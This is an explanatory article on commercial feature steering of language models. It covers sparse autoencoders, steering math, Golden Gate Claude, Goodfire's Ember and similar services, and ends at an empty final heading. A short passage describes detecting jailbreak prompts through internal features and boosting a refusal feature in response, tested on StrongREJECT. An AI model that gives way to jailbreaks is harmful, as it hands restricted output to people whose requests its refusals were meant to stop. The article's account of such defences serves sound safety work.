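# Commercial feature steering: products that control AI models from the inside

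## What is feature steering, and how does it change a model's behavior?

Feature steering changes what an AI language model writes by altering its internal calculations while it runs. The person steering picks a concept that the model represents internally, such as errors in computer code, and strengthens or weakens it. The prompt and the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced, stay the same. The technique grew out of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave the public access for 24 hours to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Companies have since sold steering to software developers as a product.

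### Activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model that appears in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the list has 1,600 numbers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list and adds to its numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Changing the list partway through therefore affects the model's later computations, including its choice of words.

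To turn a concept up, one first has to find it in these numbers. A single neuron, a unit of the network whose output is one number, may not isolate a concept, because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. Turning up that neuron would presumably produce some of all four.

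The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950. Concepts that share neurons interfere with one another, but the model can tolerate this because any one stretch of text involves only a few concepts.

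Bricken and colleagues tried to build models whose neurons each respond to only one thing, but gave up. They explain why with a model that has one on/off neuron and four possible inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one input, the model has to guess among three tokens for the others, and its average prediction error (the "loss") is about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two inputs.

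Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to be active when a recognizable concept is present. A direction is a fixed set of proportions between the numbers that make up those activations. The idea that models store concepts along straight directions is a hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on the weaker claim that it holds approximately and often enough for interventions to work.

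### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a large sample of activations. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes one value for each feature, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder holds a direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by its feature's value, and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original list. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small, on average, over the sample:

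‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, dᵢ is its direction in the decoder, and the double bars mean length. The term before the plus sign measures the reconstruction error. The term after it is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activity of the features. The penalty makes the SAE represent each activation with only a few features, which more often correspond to things a person can recognize. Without it, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features that mean nothing in particular.

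In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they missed up to 35%. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

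An SAE's features are numbered but not named. To label a feature, researchers look for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Because there are millions of features, they have another language model do most of this work. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use each explanation to predict where the feature or neuron would be active in text it had not seen. By this test, the features were clearly more interpretable than the neurons on average. They also picked four features by hand and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 passages for each, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the label). Passages that strongly activated a feature matched its label, but those that weakly activated it matched less closely. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco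 landmarks.

The grading checks that the concept is present when the feature is active, but the team had no rigorous way to check that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Astral Codex Ten reports that later work made many features look vaguer than they first had, with a supposed "God" feature being active on any awe-inspiring text or on text with no visible connection to God. A label is best read as a guess about when a feature is active. It doesn't describe what the model will do when someone turns the feature up, so a developer has to test that.

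### The steering formula

In its simplest form, steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here, h is the model's activation for one token at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is a list of the same length that points in the direction of the wanted behavior. The steering strength α sets how far to push in that direction, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The result, h′, replaces h, and the remaining layers compute from it. Steering also requires choosing the layer and the tokens at which to intervene. The middle layers worked best in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

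The vector can be an SAE feature's direction, or it can be computed by comparing activations directly. The 2023 method runs the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one activation from the other. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) use 500 responses that show the concept and 500 that do not, and take v as the difference between the two average activations. This takes far less computation than training an SAE, but one has to know in advance which concept to look for, whereas an SAE provides a list of features to search.

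On seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with simpler vectors made from a handful of examples. The simpler vectors steered about as well as features on two concepts and failed to steer usefully on the other five. This is weak evidence for SAEs because the team chose concepts on which feature steering had already succeeded, and they say the simpler vectors may do as well or better with more examples.

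A small calculation shows how adding a vector differs from two related operations. Suppose the activations h contain only two numbers, (2, 1), and a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Researchers also use "activation" for the strength of a single feature. In this example, a feature's activation is the projection of h on the feature's direction, meaning how far h extends that way, so it equals 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. This is a simplification, because a real SAE computes the value with its encoder.

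A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect whether a concept is present, for example by checking whether that 2.0 exceeds some threshold. It does not change h.

Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value whatever the input. To clamp this one to 10, the system adds the missing 8 units: (2, 1) + 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.8, 7.4). Plain addition with α = 8 gives the same result for this token. But if the next token has h = (3, 4), the feature is already at 5, so plain addition raises it to 13, while clamping adds only 5 to reach 10.

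The example also shows how steering one feature can change another. The clamp would also have raised a different feature, with the direction (1, 0), from 2 to 6.8. Real activations have thousands of numbers and most directions overlap far less than these two do, but the remaining overlap is one source of off-target effects, which are changes in behavior that the person steering did not ask for.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet by splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder the SAE had missed. They set the chosen feature's value in the reconstruction, added the remainder back unchanged, and let the later layers run, repeating this at every token. One feature is active on many kinds of coding mistakes. When they set it to three times its highest recorded value and gave the model correct Python code, the model made up an error message.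 When they set it to minus five times that value and gave the model faulty code, the model printed the output the code would have produced without the bug. They also raised a feature for addition while asking about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Because these examples were selected, they show that features can control behavior in the way their labels suggest, but not how often they do.

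### Why a large push damages the output

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values beyond any in the training sample to get an interesting effect, and they mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the highest recorded value. At around 100 times that value, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

This happens largely because models contain normalization steps that rescale an activation to a standard size. With the earlier direction, (0.6, 0.8), and α = 1,000, the activation (2, 1) becomes (602, 801), and a very different activation, (−1, 3), becomes (599, 803). Rescaled to length 1, both are about (0.6, 0.8). The difference between them has almost disappeared, along with the model's information about what the user asked. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this result for standard language models: as α grows, the output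 stops depending on the prompt and converges to whichever tokens align with the steering vector.

Steering at moderate strengths has less dramatic effects but still has drawbacks. The same paper shows that, in a simplified model, most tokens related to the target concept become more likely as α rises, then less likely as a few tokens come to dominate. The α at which they peak varies by prompt, so no single setting suits every request. Near α = 0, the model's error on ordinary text grows with the square of α, so light steering adds little error. The paper's experiments on eleven models broadly matched these predictions.

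*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports the same trade-off in SAE-based steering toward seven types of question. Raising α improved the match with the wanted type, but high values made fluency and formatting worse. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which shrinks the steered activation back to its original length and keeps its position along v within a set range. This helped consistently in the paper's tests.

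### Prompting, fine-tuning and access

Developers could already change a model's behavior by writing a better prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further so that its weights change.

| | What it changes | Access it needs | Who can offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Permission to send the model text | Anyone who can use the model |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, training data and computing power | The model's developer, or anyone holding the weights |
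| Steering | The activations, during a run | The ability to edit activations as the model runs | Whoever runs the model |

Like prompting, steering is easy to undo, because setting α to zero restores the original model. Like fine-tuning, it acts inside the model rather than through text. Ostermann and colleagues rate every kind of steering as reversible, but they list both compute and data as requirements for steering with learned dictionaries such as SAEs, because someone has to train the dictionary first. Even Goodfire, which sold steering, advises customers in its 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* to fine-tune if they want to give a model new knowledge, since steering can only draw on what the model already contains.

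Steering and prompting affect a model differently. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, unlike common steering methods, which often underperform prompting. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. A prompt may still lead to much the same visible answer, but the proof shows that steering is a separate way to influence the model, one that is unavailable to customers who can only type prompts.

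Steering changes a model's internal computation while it runs, so a provider must either run the model or hold its weights. By contrast, prompting works on any model that accepts text, and a developer can fine-tune a closed model for a customer without releasing the weights. Anthropic can steer Claude, but an outside company cannot unless Anthropic builds an interface for it. Most steering products therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies one such arrangement, in which a developer adds a fixed steering vector to an open-weight model and offers the result as a service. Users send and receive text but cannot see or change the vector.

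## What did the public demonstrations of steered models show?

Anthropic opened Golden Gate Claude, a steered model, to the public for a day in May 2024, the same week that *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared. Companies and individuals have since steered other models in public, including an image generator and a language model with a trillion parameters. These demonstrations show that features influence what a model produces and that steering can be applied to very large models. They provide much less evidence about how precise, reliable or useful steering is. The most detailed measurements come from a 2025 attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open-weight model.

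### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature with a single prompt. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and checked which features in their largest SAE were most active on the word "Bridge". The top feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four were active on the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

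Two checks suggested that the top feature tracks the bridge itself and not just its English name. It was the most active feature, on average, in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language the team showed. Although they had trained the SAE only on text, the feature also came first when they gave the model a picture of the bridge and ignored features active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

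The team then clamped the feature to 10 times its highest value in the SAE's training data, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how strongly it clamped the feature in the public version.

Users reached that version by clicking a bridge icon on claude.ai. According to Anthropic, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison recorded similar results in his blog post *Golden Gate Claude*. When he asked for pet pelican names, the model first suggested "Golden Gate". In its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it instructed him to pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination", which it said would remain open to pedestrians.

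Anthropic contrasted steering with prompting Claude to pretend to be a bridge, and with fine-tuning. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It wrote that being able to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work, and that with further research the same techniques could help make them safer.

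The intervention was "surgical" in that it changed only one feature out of about 34 million, but it affected answers on unrelated topics, including a pretzel recipe. The clamp applies to every request, without checking whether the Golden Gate Bridge is relevant. This made the demonstration funny and memorable, but a paying customer would consider it a defect. For example, a tour company might want its assistant to recommend the bridge to visitors, but not to mention it when someone asks for a refund.

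### What the bridge model established

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects the model's behavior. The feature's label is not enough to establish this, because a feature could be active on every mention of the bridge without influencing later layers. To test for an effect, the team clamped the feature on prompts where it would otherwise have been inactive. They changed only its value, and the model's answers turned to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues write that they ran their steering experiments to establish this causal effect, not to improve steering performance.

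It is less clear that the feature has the same effect in ordinary use, because its value normally stays far below 10 times the recorded maximum. The team suspects it needed such large values because it was changing only one feature, when several related features would usually be active too. Other features can also make the model talk about bridges. When a feature for transit infrastructure was clamped to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have. An answer about a bridge therefore doesn't show that the model represents the concept in a single feature.

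The paper's other examples illustrate how unpredictable steering can be. With the feature for coding mistakes at a large negative value, the model rewrote a faulty function without the bug, but only after the team added the symbol for a new line of Python input to the end of the prompt. The team describes this behavior as sensitive to the details of the prompt. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, the model wrote racist text, as the feature's label suggests, but it alternated this with denouncing itself for having written it, which nobody had asked for.

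A developer also needs the SAE to contain the right feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They are also more cautious about safety than the announcement was, writing that the work does not show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

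### Goodfire's demonstrations with Llama

Goodfire began showing steered models to the public a few months later, when its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) announced a desktop interface for steering Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

In November 2024 Goodfire presented Conscious Llama, a Llama model it had altered with feature steering, and illustrated it with a screenshot of an example response. The company emphasized that feature interventions take effect immediately and effectively create a new model. This is convenient for developers, who would have to wait for a training run with fine-tuning. But an example response doesn't show how the model behaves on other prompts, and whatever a model steered this way writes about its own consciousness is very poor evidence that it is conscious, since the steered Claude described itself as a bridge.

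In December 2024, Goodfire went a little further with a demonstration on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. It asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature to make it talk like a pirate. It repeated this at various steering strengths and had Claude rate, from 0 to 100, whether each answer was both coherent and pirate-like. Scoring the two together is sensible because an answer can sound like a pirate and still be incoherent. But the example covers one behavior and one question, so it can't show how well the same setting would work elsewhere.

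Mark Bissell of Goodfire gave a live demonstration at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair using Ember, the company's hosted steering platform. He took a case in which a Llama model failed to keep something confidential, inspected the features involved and steered one of them. AI Engineer, the conference's organizer, describes this as a narrow result, showing that a developer can inspect and change one particular failure. Guarantees like those of conventional software are still a goal. Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo interface and API in February 2026.

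### Painting with features

Paint with Ember, which Goodfire released in May 2025, applied steering to images. It uses SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) explains that at one early layer, where the overall composition is settled, the model divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each with its own activation. A user can therefore steer one part of the picture directly, whereas Golden Gate Claude had the same feature clamped throughout every answer.

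Goodfire trained an SAE with 10,240 features on these activations. Hundreds of features are active across a typical image, which is too many to adjust by hand, so the tool groups them into a few concepts for each image. It does this with non-negative matrix factorization:

X ≈ WH

Here X is a table that records how active each feature (column) is in each patch (row). W records how strongly each concept is present in each patch, and H records how much of each feature each concept contains. None of the numbers can be negative, so a concept is always a sum of features. Goodfire found that dividing a picture into three to eight concepts, such as "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field", was usually the most intuitive.

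Painting a concept onto part of the canvas raises the concept's values in W for those patches. Dragging moves the values to other patches, and erasing removes them. A user can also edit H to change what the concept looks like, for example to make a sailboat look more like a ship with large sails.

Some features adapted to their surroundings. When Goodfire painted a "fighting" feature between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. A feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress gave a monkey paws instead of human hands. The choice of feature also mattered. No single feature represented a whole cat's head, and painting with only the strongest feature in Goodfire's "cat head" concept produced a strange creature rather than a cat. Text prompts could conflict with the painted concepts in unintuitive ways. After user testing, Goodfire limited the prompt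 to setting the style.

Goodfire gave no figures for how often an edit produced what the user wanted, but some academic work supports the claim that the features cause the changes. *One-Step Is Enough* (2025) presents a benchmark for editing images by turning individual SAE features on and off, and reports that SDXL-Turbo's features causally influence the picture. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, a public demonstration from the Swiss university EPFL, proposes that the layer Goodfire used determines what appears in the image, while other layers add details, colors and textures.

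### Steering a trillion-parameter model

In early 2026 Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering a large model takes little extra computation once a direction has been found in its activations. The obstacle is collecting enough activations to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which finds such directions. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) estimates that training one takes tens of millions of tokens for a small model and billions for a model of Kimi's size.

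The company modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, to save activations without slowing the model down much. A machine with eight graphics processors handled 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines could collect activations for 3 billion tokens in about six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware. The data came from a single layer and took up about 33 terabytes after compression. This is solid evidence that collecting activations is practical at close to the scale of leading commercial models, at least for a company with 80 graphics processors available.

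Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and used it to turn features up and down while the model was still reasoning. It published examples but no measurements of how well the steering worked. Goodfire wrote that prompting generally affects a model's outputs but not its underlying reasoning. That seems too strong, because the model reads the prompt before it starts to reason and can respond to instructions in it. Steering is more distinctive in that it can change the reasoning partway through without stopping the model or adding text.

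### Reproducing Golden Gate Claude

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, tried to recreate the Claude demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris. Using a publicly available SAE, he found one clear feature for the tower in layer 15 of the model's 32. The feature's highest recorded value was 4.77.

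The right steering strength depended on the question, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. But when the model was asked for ideas for starting a business, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 it clearly mentioned the tower.

Anthropic's researchers had often used 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum, which in Louapre's setup would mean strengths of about 25 to 50. Above 20, he almost always got gibberish. He could not explain the difference, but suggested that Claude's size might have helped or that Anthropic might have picked an unusually suitable feature. The same multiple of a feature's maximum may also be a larger push, relative to the activations, in one model than in another. Activations in Llama's layer 15 are typically about 15 long, so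 a push of 50 is more than three times as long as the activation it modifies. Louapre's best results came at roughly half the typical length. Ten times the bridge feature's maximum may have been a smaller push relative to Claude's activations.

He tested that setting on 400 varied requests and had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 for including the Eiffel Tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steered model averaged 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 respectively. When he instead told the unsteered model in its system prompt to mention the tower in every response, its fluency averaged 1.55. On a combined score that is zero if an answer gets zero on any of the three measures, the prompted model got 1.67 and the steered one 0.44. The harmonic mean of the steered model's three averages would be about 1.0, so the much lower combined score implies that many answers got zero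 on at least one measure.

Louapre then improved the method. Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, made the model mention the tower in more answers than simple addition did, without making them less fluent. Penalizing repeated words and making the model's word choices less random reduced the gibberish. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once added little, possibly because the features were redundant. Steering still performed worse than the one-paragraph system prompt, and about 20% of requests still scored zero on at least one measure. The experiment covered one concept in one small model, but it directly tested the behavior that made Golden Gate Claude famous.

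## How do commercial steering services work?

A commercial steering service runs a model on its own computers and lets customers change the model's features over the internet. Louapre had to find an SAE for Llama, pick out an Eiffel Tower feature and try one strength after another. A service supplies the model and the SAE, and may also choose the features and strengths.

The main example is Ember, which Goodfire launched in December 2024 for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire called it the first hosted API (an interface that other programs can send requests to) for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Goodfire has since deprecated the API, but its documentation still shows how a developer would use such a product.

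### Creating a variant

The developer got an access key, installed Goodfire's Python library and named one of the two Llama models to create a "variant", Goodfire's term for a set of edits to a model. A new variant had no edits, so it behaved like the original Llama.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows how to save a finished variant as JSON, a text format for structured data, and load it later. The file stores the developer's edits rather than a copy of the model, so it is far smaller than a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, which may need its own copy of up to 70 billion weights.

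Goodfire presented this as a way to serve different kinds of customers. A company with 10 customer segments, each wanting a different level of detail, could adjust a few feature values for each one instead of maintaining 10 prompts. This saves less work than it seems to, because the company would still have to test 10 sets of values, and a colleague can understand a prompt more easily than a list of numbers.

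### Finding features

The simplest way for a developer to find a feature was to search by typing a phrase. Ember then returned the features whose labels were closest to the phrase in meaning, as Goodfire's *Accessing Features* explains. Goodfire had already filtered out features it considered potentially harmful.

Search depended on the quality of the feature labels. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a tutorial for an earlier version of the service, searches Llama 3 8B for "talk like a pirate". The top result is a feature for role-playing as a pirate. The others cover pirate language, pirate characters in fiction, mentions of rum, and the model's turn to speak while role-playing as an expert. Someone building a pirate chatbot presumably wants the first, since turning up the rum feature might produce text about rum instead.

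The tutorial also lists a feature's nearest neighbors, which are the features whose directions in the SAE's decoder are most similar to its own. The whale feature's neighbors include features for coral reefs, elephants, naval warfare and seafood restaurants. Their directions may overlap with the whale feature's, so the list can help users decide which off-target effects to look for.

A developer who found a behavior easier to show than to describe could give Ember two sets of conversations. Ember returned one group of features that steered toward the first set and another that steered toward the second. In Goodfire's example, a user asks the model how it is, and the model says it is doing well in one conversation and answers in pirate speech in the other. The sample code stores the results as "formal" and "informal" features, but Ember can't separate informality from pirate speech using a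 single pair like this. The developer would need more pairs that differed only in formality. Ember could also re-sort the results by how well they matched a written description.

When a model gives a bad answer, the developer may want to know which features were active as it wrote. Ember could list them for a whole conversation or a single token. By default it ranked features by the number of tokens on which they were active, but it could also use their average, highest or total activation. Ranking by number of tokens can put a feature for sentence structure, which may be active on nearly every token, above the feature that caused a mistake, which may be very active on just one. To confirm that a feature caused the answer, the developer still has to steer it, as Bissell did in his live demonstration.

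### Setting values and calling the model

Each feature got a value, usually between −1 and 1. Unlike Louapre, the developer didn't have to choose a layer or work out how large the model's activations were. The best value could still vary from one prompt to another.

The earlier version offered two ways to apply a value. "Pinning" was the same as clamping. "Nudging", the default, biased the model toward the feature. Goodfire describes nudging as amplifying a feature where it is already present, but its own example suggests that nudging could also introduce a feature that was absent. With a pirate feature nudged to 0.6, the model answered "Hello. How are you?" with "Ahoy matey!", although nothing in the prompt was about pirates.

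The developer could then send messages to the variant. Ember accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, which many applications already used, so it was easy to try in an existing application. A developer could keep using OpenAI's Python library, point it at Goodfire's address and attach the variant's edits to each request. The requests went to a Llama model on Goodfire's servers, so developers couldn't steer OpenAI's models this way.

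Because each request included the edits, Goodfire could presumably run one copy of Llama for many customers and apply different edits for each. Hosting a separate fine-tuned model for every customer makes it harder to share hardware.

### Auto Steer

Auto Steer chose both the features and their values from a short description such as "be funny". *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum that calls the tool a beta, notes that the description was the only input the user had to provide. According to Goodfire's *Auto Steer*, the tool worked in four steps:

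1. It generated contrasting examples, some with the desired behavior and some without it.
2. It identified the features that best distinguished the two groups.
3. It determined the values of those features that would best encourage the behavior.
4. It returned a set of edits, each consisting of a feature and a value.

The first two steps automate the comparison of conversations described above, and they have the same weakness. If the funny examples are shorter than the serious ones, features for short answers will help distinguish the groups. The user may then get a model that is funny and terse.

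Auto Steer usually changed several features at once. If each edit simply adds to the activations, the combined effect is:

h′ = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of the ith chosen feature and αᵢ is its strength. The sum of these terms is a single steering vector, which is why *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Steer as a generator of steering vectors made from multiple features. Unlike a vector made by subtracting average activations, this one comes with a list of features, so the developer can delete any that don't belong, such as the feature for short answers.

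The third step is the hardest to assess, because Goodfire's description doesn't explain how the tool judged which values were best. A value that makes a model as funny as possible may also make it worse at answering questions. Sprejer and colleagues found that Auto Steer changed behavior more than a simple prompt did but made answers less accurate and less coherent. Auto Steer could save developers the work of searching for features, but Goodfire still advised them to write specific descriptions, adjust the number of features and test the results.

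### Conditional steering

Conditional steering applies an edit only when another feature is active, so that a steered model doesn't bring up a bridge in a pretzel recipe. In simplified form, the rule is:

h′ = h + αv if f > t, and h′ = h otherwise

Here f is the activation of the feature that triggers the edit, and t is a threshold that the developer chooses. The service measures one feature, much as a probe would, to determine whether to change another.

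Goodfire's tutorial sets a pirate feature to 0.5 whenever the whale feature goes above 0.1, either in the prompt or in the model's answer. The model gives an ordinary description when asked about squids, but begins "Whales, matey!" when asked about whales. This shows that the mechanism can work, but two questions are too few to tell how often it triggers at the wrong time.

Features can be weakly active on related concepts, so a trigger with a low threshold may apply the edit too often, while one with a high threshold may miss cases where the developer wanted it. Goodfire's later examples, which use different models, set the threshold for whales at 0.75. A developer would have to find a suitable threshold by testing it on real conversations.

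A feature can also detect a topic correctly when the topic doesn't justify the edit. Suppose the tour company from the previous section turns up its bridge recommendations whenever a bridge feature is active. A customer asking for a refund on a bridge tour will also trigger the rule. Ember let developers combine conditions for cases like this. The company could require the bridge feature to be above 0.5 and a refund feature to be below 0.3, if the SAE had a usable refund feature.

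Goodfire also offered AutoConditional, which generated a condition from a description. Given "when the model talks about whales and penguins", it created a condition that required both animals to be present. As with Auto Steer, developers didn't have to choose features by hand, and Goodfire recommended it for quick prototypes.

A condition could also stop the answer or run a function the developer had written, instead of steering the model. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, describes an example in which a feature for Coca-Cola becomes active while the model is writing. The application stops the model, adds information about a brand partnership to the system prompt, and has the model continue from where it left off. Ember detects the topic here without changing any feature, and the added text changes the answer.

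Goodfire suggested two other uses that do involve steering. In one, a customer service agent offers bigger discounts when it detects that a customer is angry. Steering might make the model more generous, but it can't enforce a maximum discount, so the company would still need ordinary software for that. Customers might also learn to sound angry to get a bigger discount.

The other use was protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When the model's features indicated a jailbreak, Ember strengthened a feature for refusing. Goodfire tested this with prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, and claimed that the method drastically improved resistance without affecting performance, latency or cost. The claim about performance depends on Ember rarely mistaking harmless requests for jailbreaks. Jailbreak prompts can't test this, because the model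 is supposed to refuse them.

### Prices and limits

Goodfire charged by the token, counting both the text a customer sent and the text the model wrote. Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* gives the prices during a closed beta, and Contrary Research gives higher prices in a later profile of the company:

| Model size | Closed beta, per million tokens | Later price, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | $0.18 | $0.35 |
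| 70B | $0.88 | $1.90 |

The later prices are roughly double the earlier ones. An increase is plausible, because Goodfire had said it expected to change its prices as it approached a public launch, but the later figures are second-hand. During the beta, customers who just wanted to see which features were active in a message paid only for input tokens.

Contrary Research also reports that each organization could process 50,000 tokens per minute across all of Ember's functions. If a typical exchange takes 1,000 tokens, that allows 50 exchanges per minute. A customer who used the larger model at the limit all day would process 72 million tokens and pay about $137. This limit would have suited experiments and small applications, but a popular consumer product would have needed a higher one.

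Auto Steer and AutoConditional had a separate limit of 30 requests per minute, compared with 1,000 for searching or re-sorting features. Contrary Research infers that the more advanced functions cost "exponentially" more to run. A large difference in cost is plausible, because searching only compares a phrase with existing labels, while Auto Steer has to generate examples, run the model on them and choose values. But the limits don't establish it, since a company can set them for other reasons. A developer would normally run Auto Steer once per behavior and then reuse the edits, so the lower limit probably mattered less than the limit on tokens.

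### Other ways to sell steering

Tilde, a startup founded in 2024, released Sieve a week before Ember came out. Contrary Research describes Sieve as a complete pipeline for using SAEs to control models precisely, so its method is close to Ember's. Tilde later shifted its focus to infrastructure that reduces the cost of training interpretability models.

Wisent, founded in 2025, compares activations from contrasting examples and uses the differences to detect or change a behavior, without training an SAE. According to Contrary Research, customers can tune these filters on small datasets and start using them within minutes. Supporting a new model takes less work without an SAE, but the customer has no list of features to browse and can't easily see what else the resulting direction contains.

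Guide Labs builds steerable concepts into its models from the start. An SAE trained on a finished model can miss concepts that a customer needs. Training a model around a set of concepts could avoid this for the concepts in the set. But the customer has to switch to a new model instead of adding steering to the one it already uses.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAEs from companies and academic researchers, has a steering API too. It gives developers more direct control than Ember did. They can upload their own steering vectors and specify the layer at which to apply them. Neuronpedia offers three methods:

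- Simple Additive adds the vector, multiplied by the chosen strength. This is the default.
- Orthogonal Decomp multiplies the part of the activation that lies along the vector by the strength and leaves the rest alone.
- Projection Cap stops the activation from extending further along the vector than the strength allows.

The same strength therefore has very different effects under each method. Suppose that the vector has length 1 and the strength is 3. The table shows how far the activation extends along the vector afterward, for three tokens that start at 0, 2 and 5:

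| Method | Starts at 0 | Starts at 2 | Starts at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Orthogonal Decomp | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Projection Cap | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Only the additive method can introduce a concept that is absent. Multiplying amplifies a concept that is already there. A cap changes nothing until the concept exceeds a set limit, so a developer who wants a model to be less sarcastic without affecting its other answers might prefer a cap to subtracting a fixed amount at every token.

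### Which services still operate

In February 2026, about 14 months after launching Ember, Goodfire added a notice to its website that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. In software, "deprecated" usually means a company no longer recommends or develops a product and may remove it. The notice includes no shutdown date, but AI Engineer already refers to the interfaces as historical.

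In April 2025, Goodfire wrote that Ember had grown into a general platform for studying many kinds of AI models, and described the Llama service as an early application. The notice therefore ended one steering product, not the company's interpretability work. By June 2026, Goodfire had published terms of use for Silico, a platform to which customers connect their own models.

Neuronpedia was still documenting its steering API in 2026. It is less clear whether the smaller companies Tilde and Wisent still sell steering, because Contrary Research's profile dates from around August 2025.

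Developers who used Ember can continue some of their work without it. Goodfire released the SAEs behind the service in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), and Neuronpedia lists the one for the larger model. A developer can download an SAE, run the matching Llama model and steer the same features. But a saved variant only records which features to change, by how much and under what conditions. Without Goodfire's API, the developer needs new software to apply those changes and enough computing power to run a model with up to 70 billion parameters.

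## Does steering control a model better than prompting?

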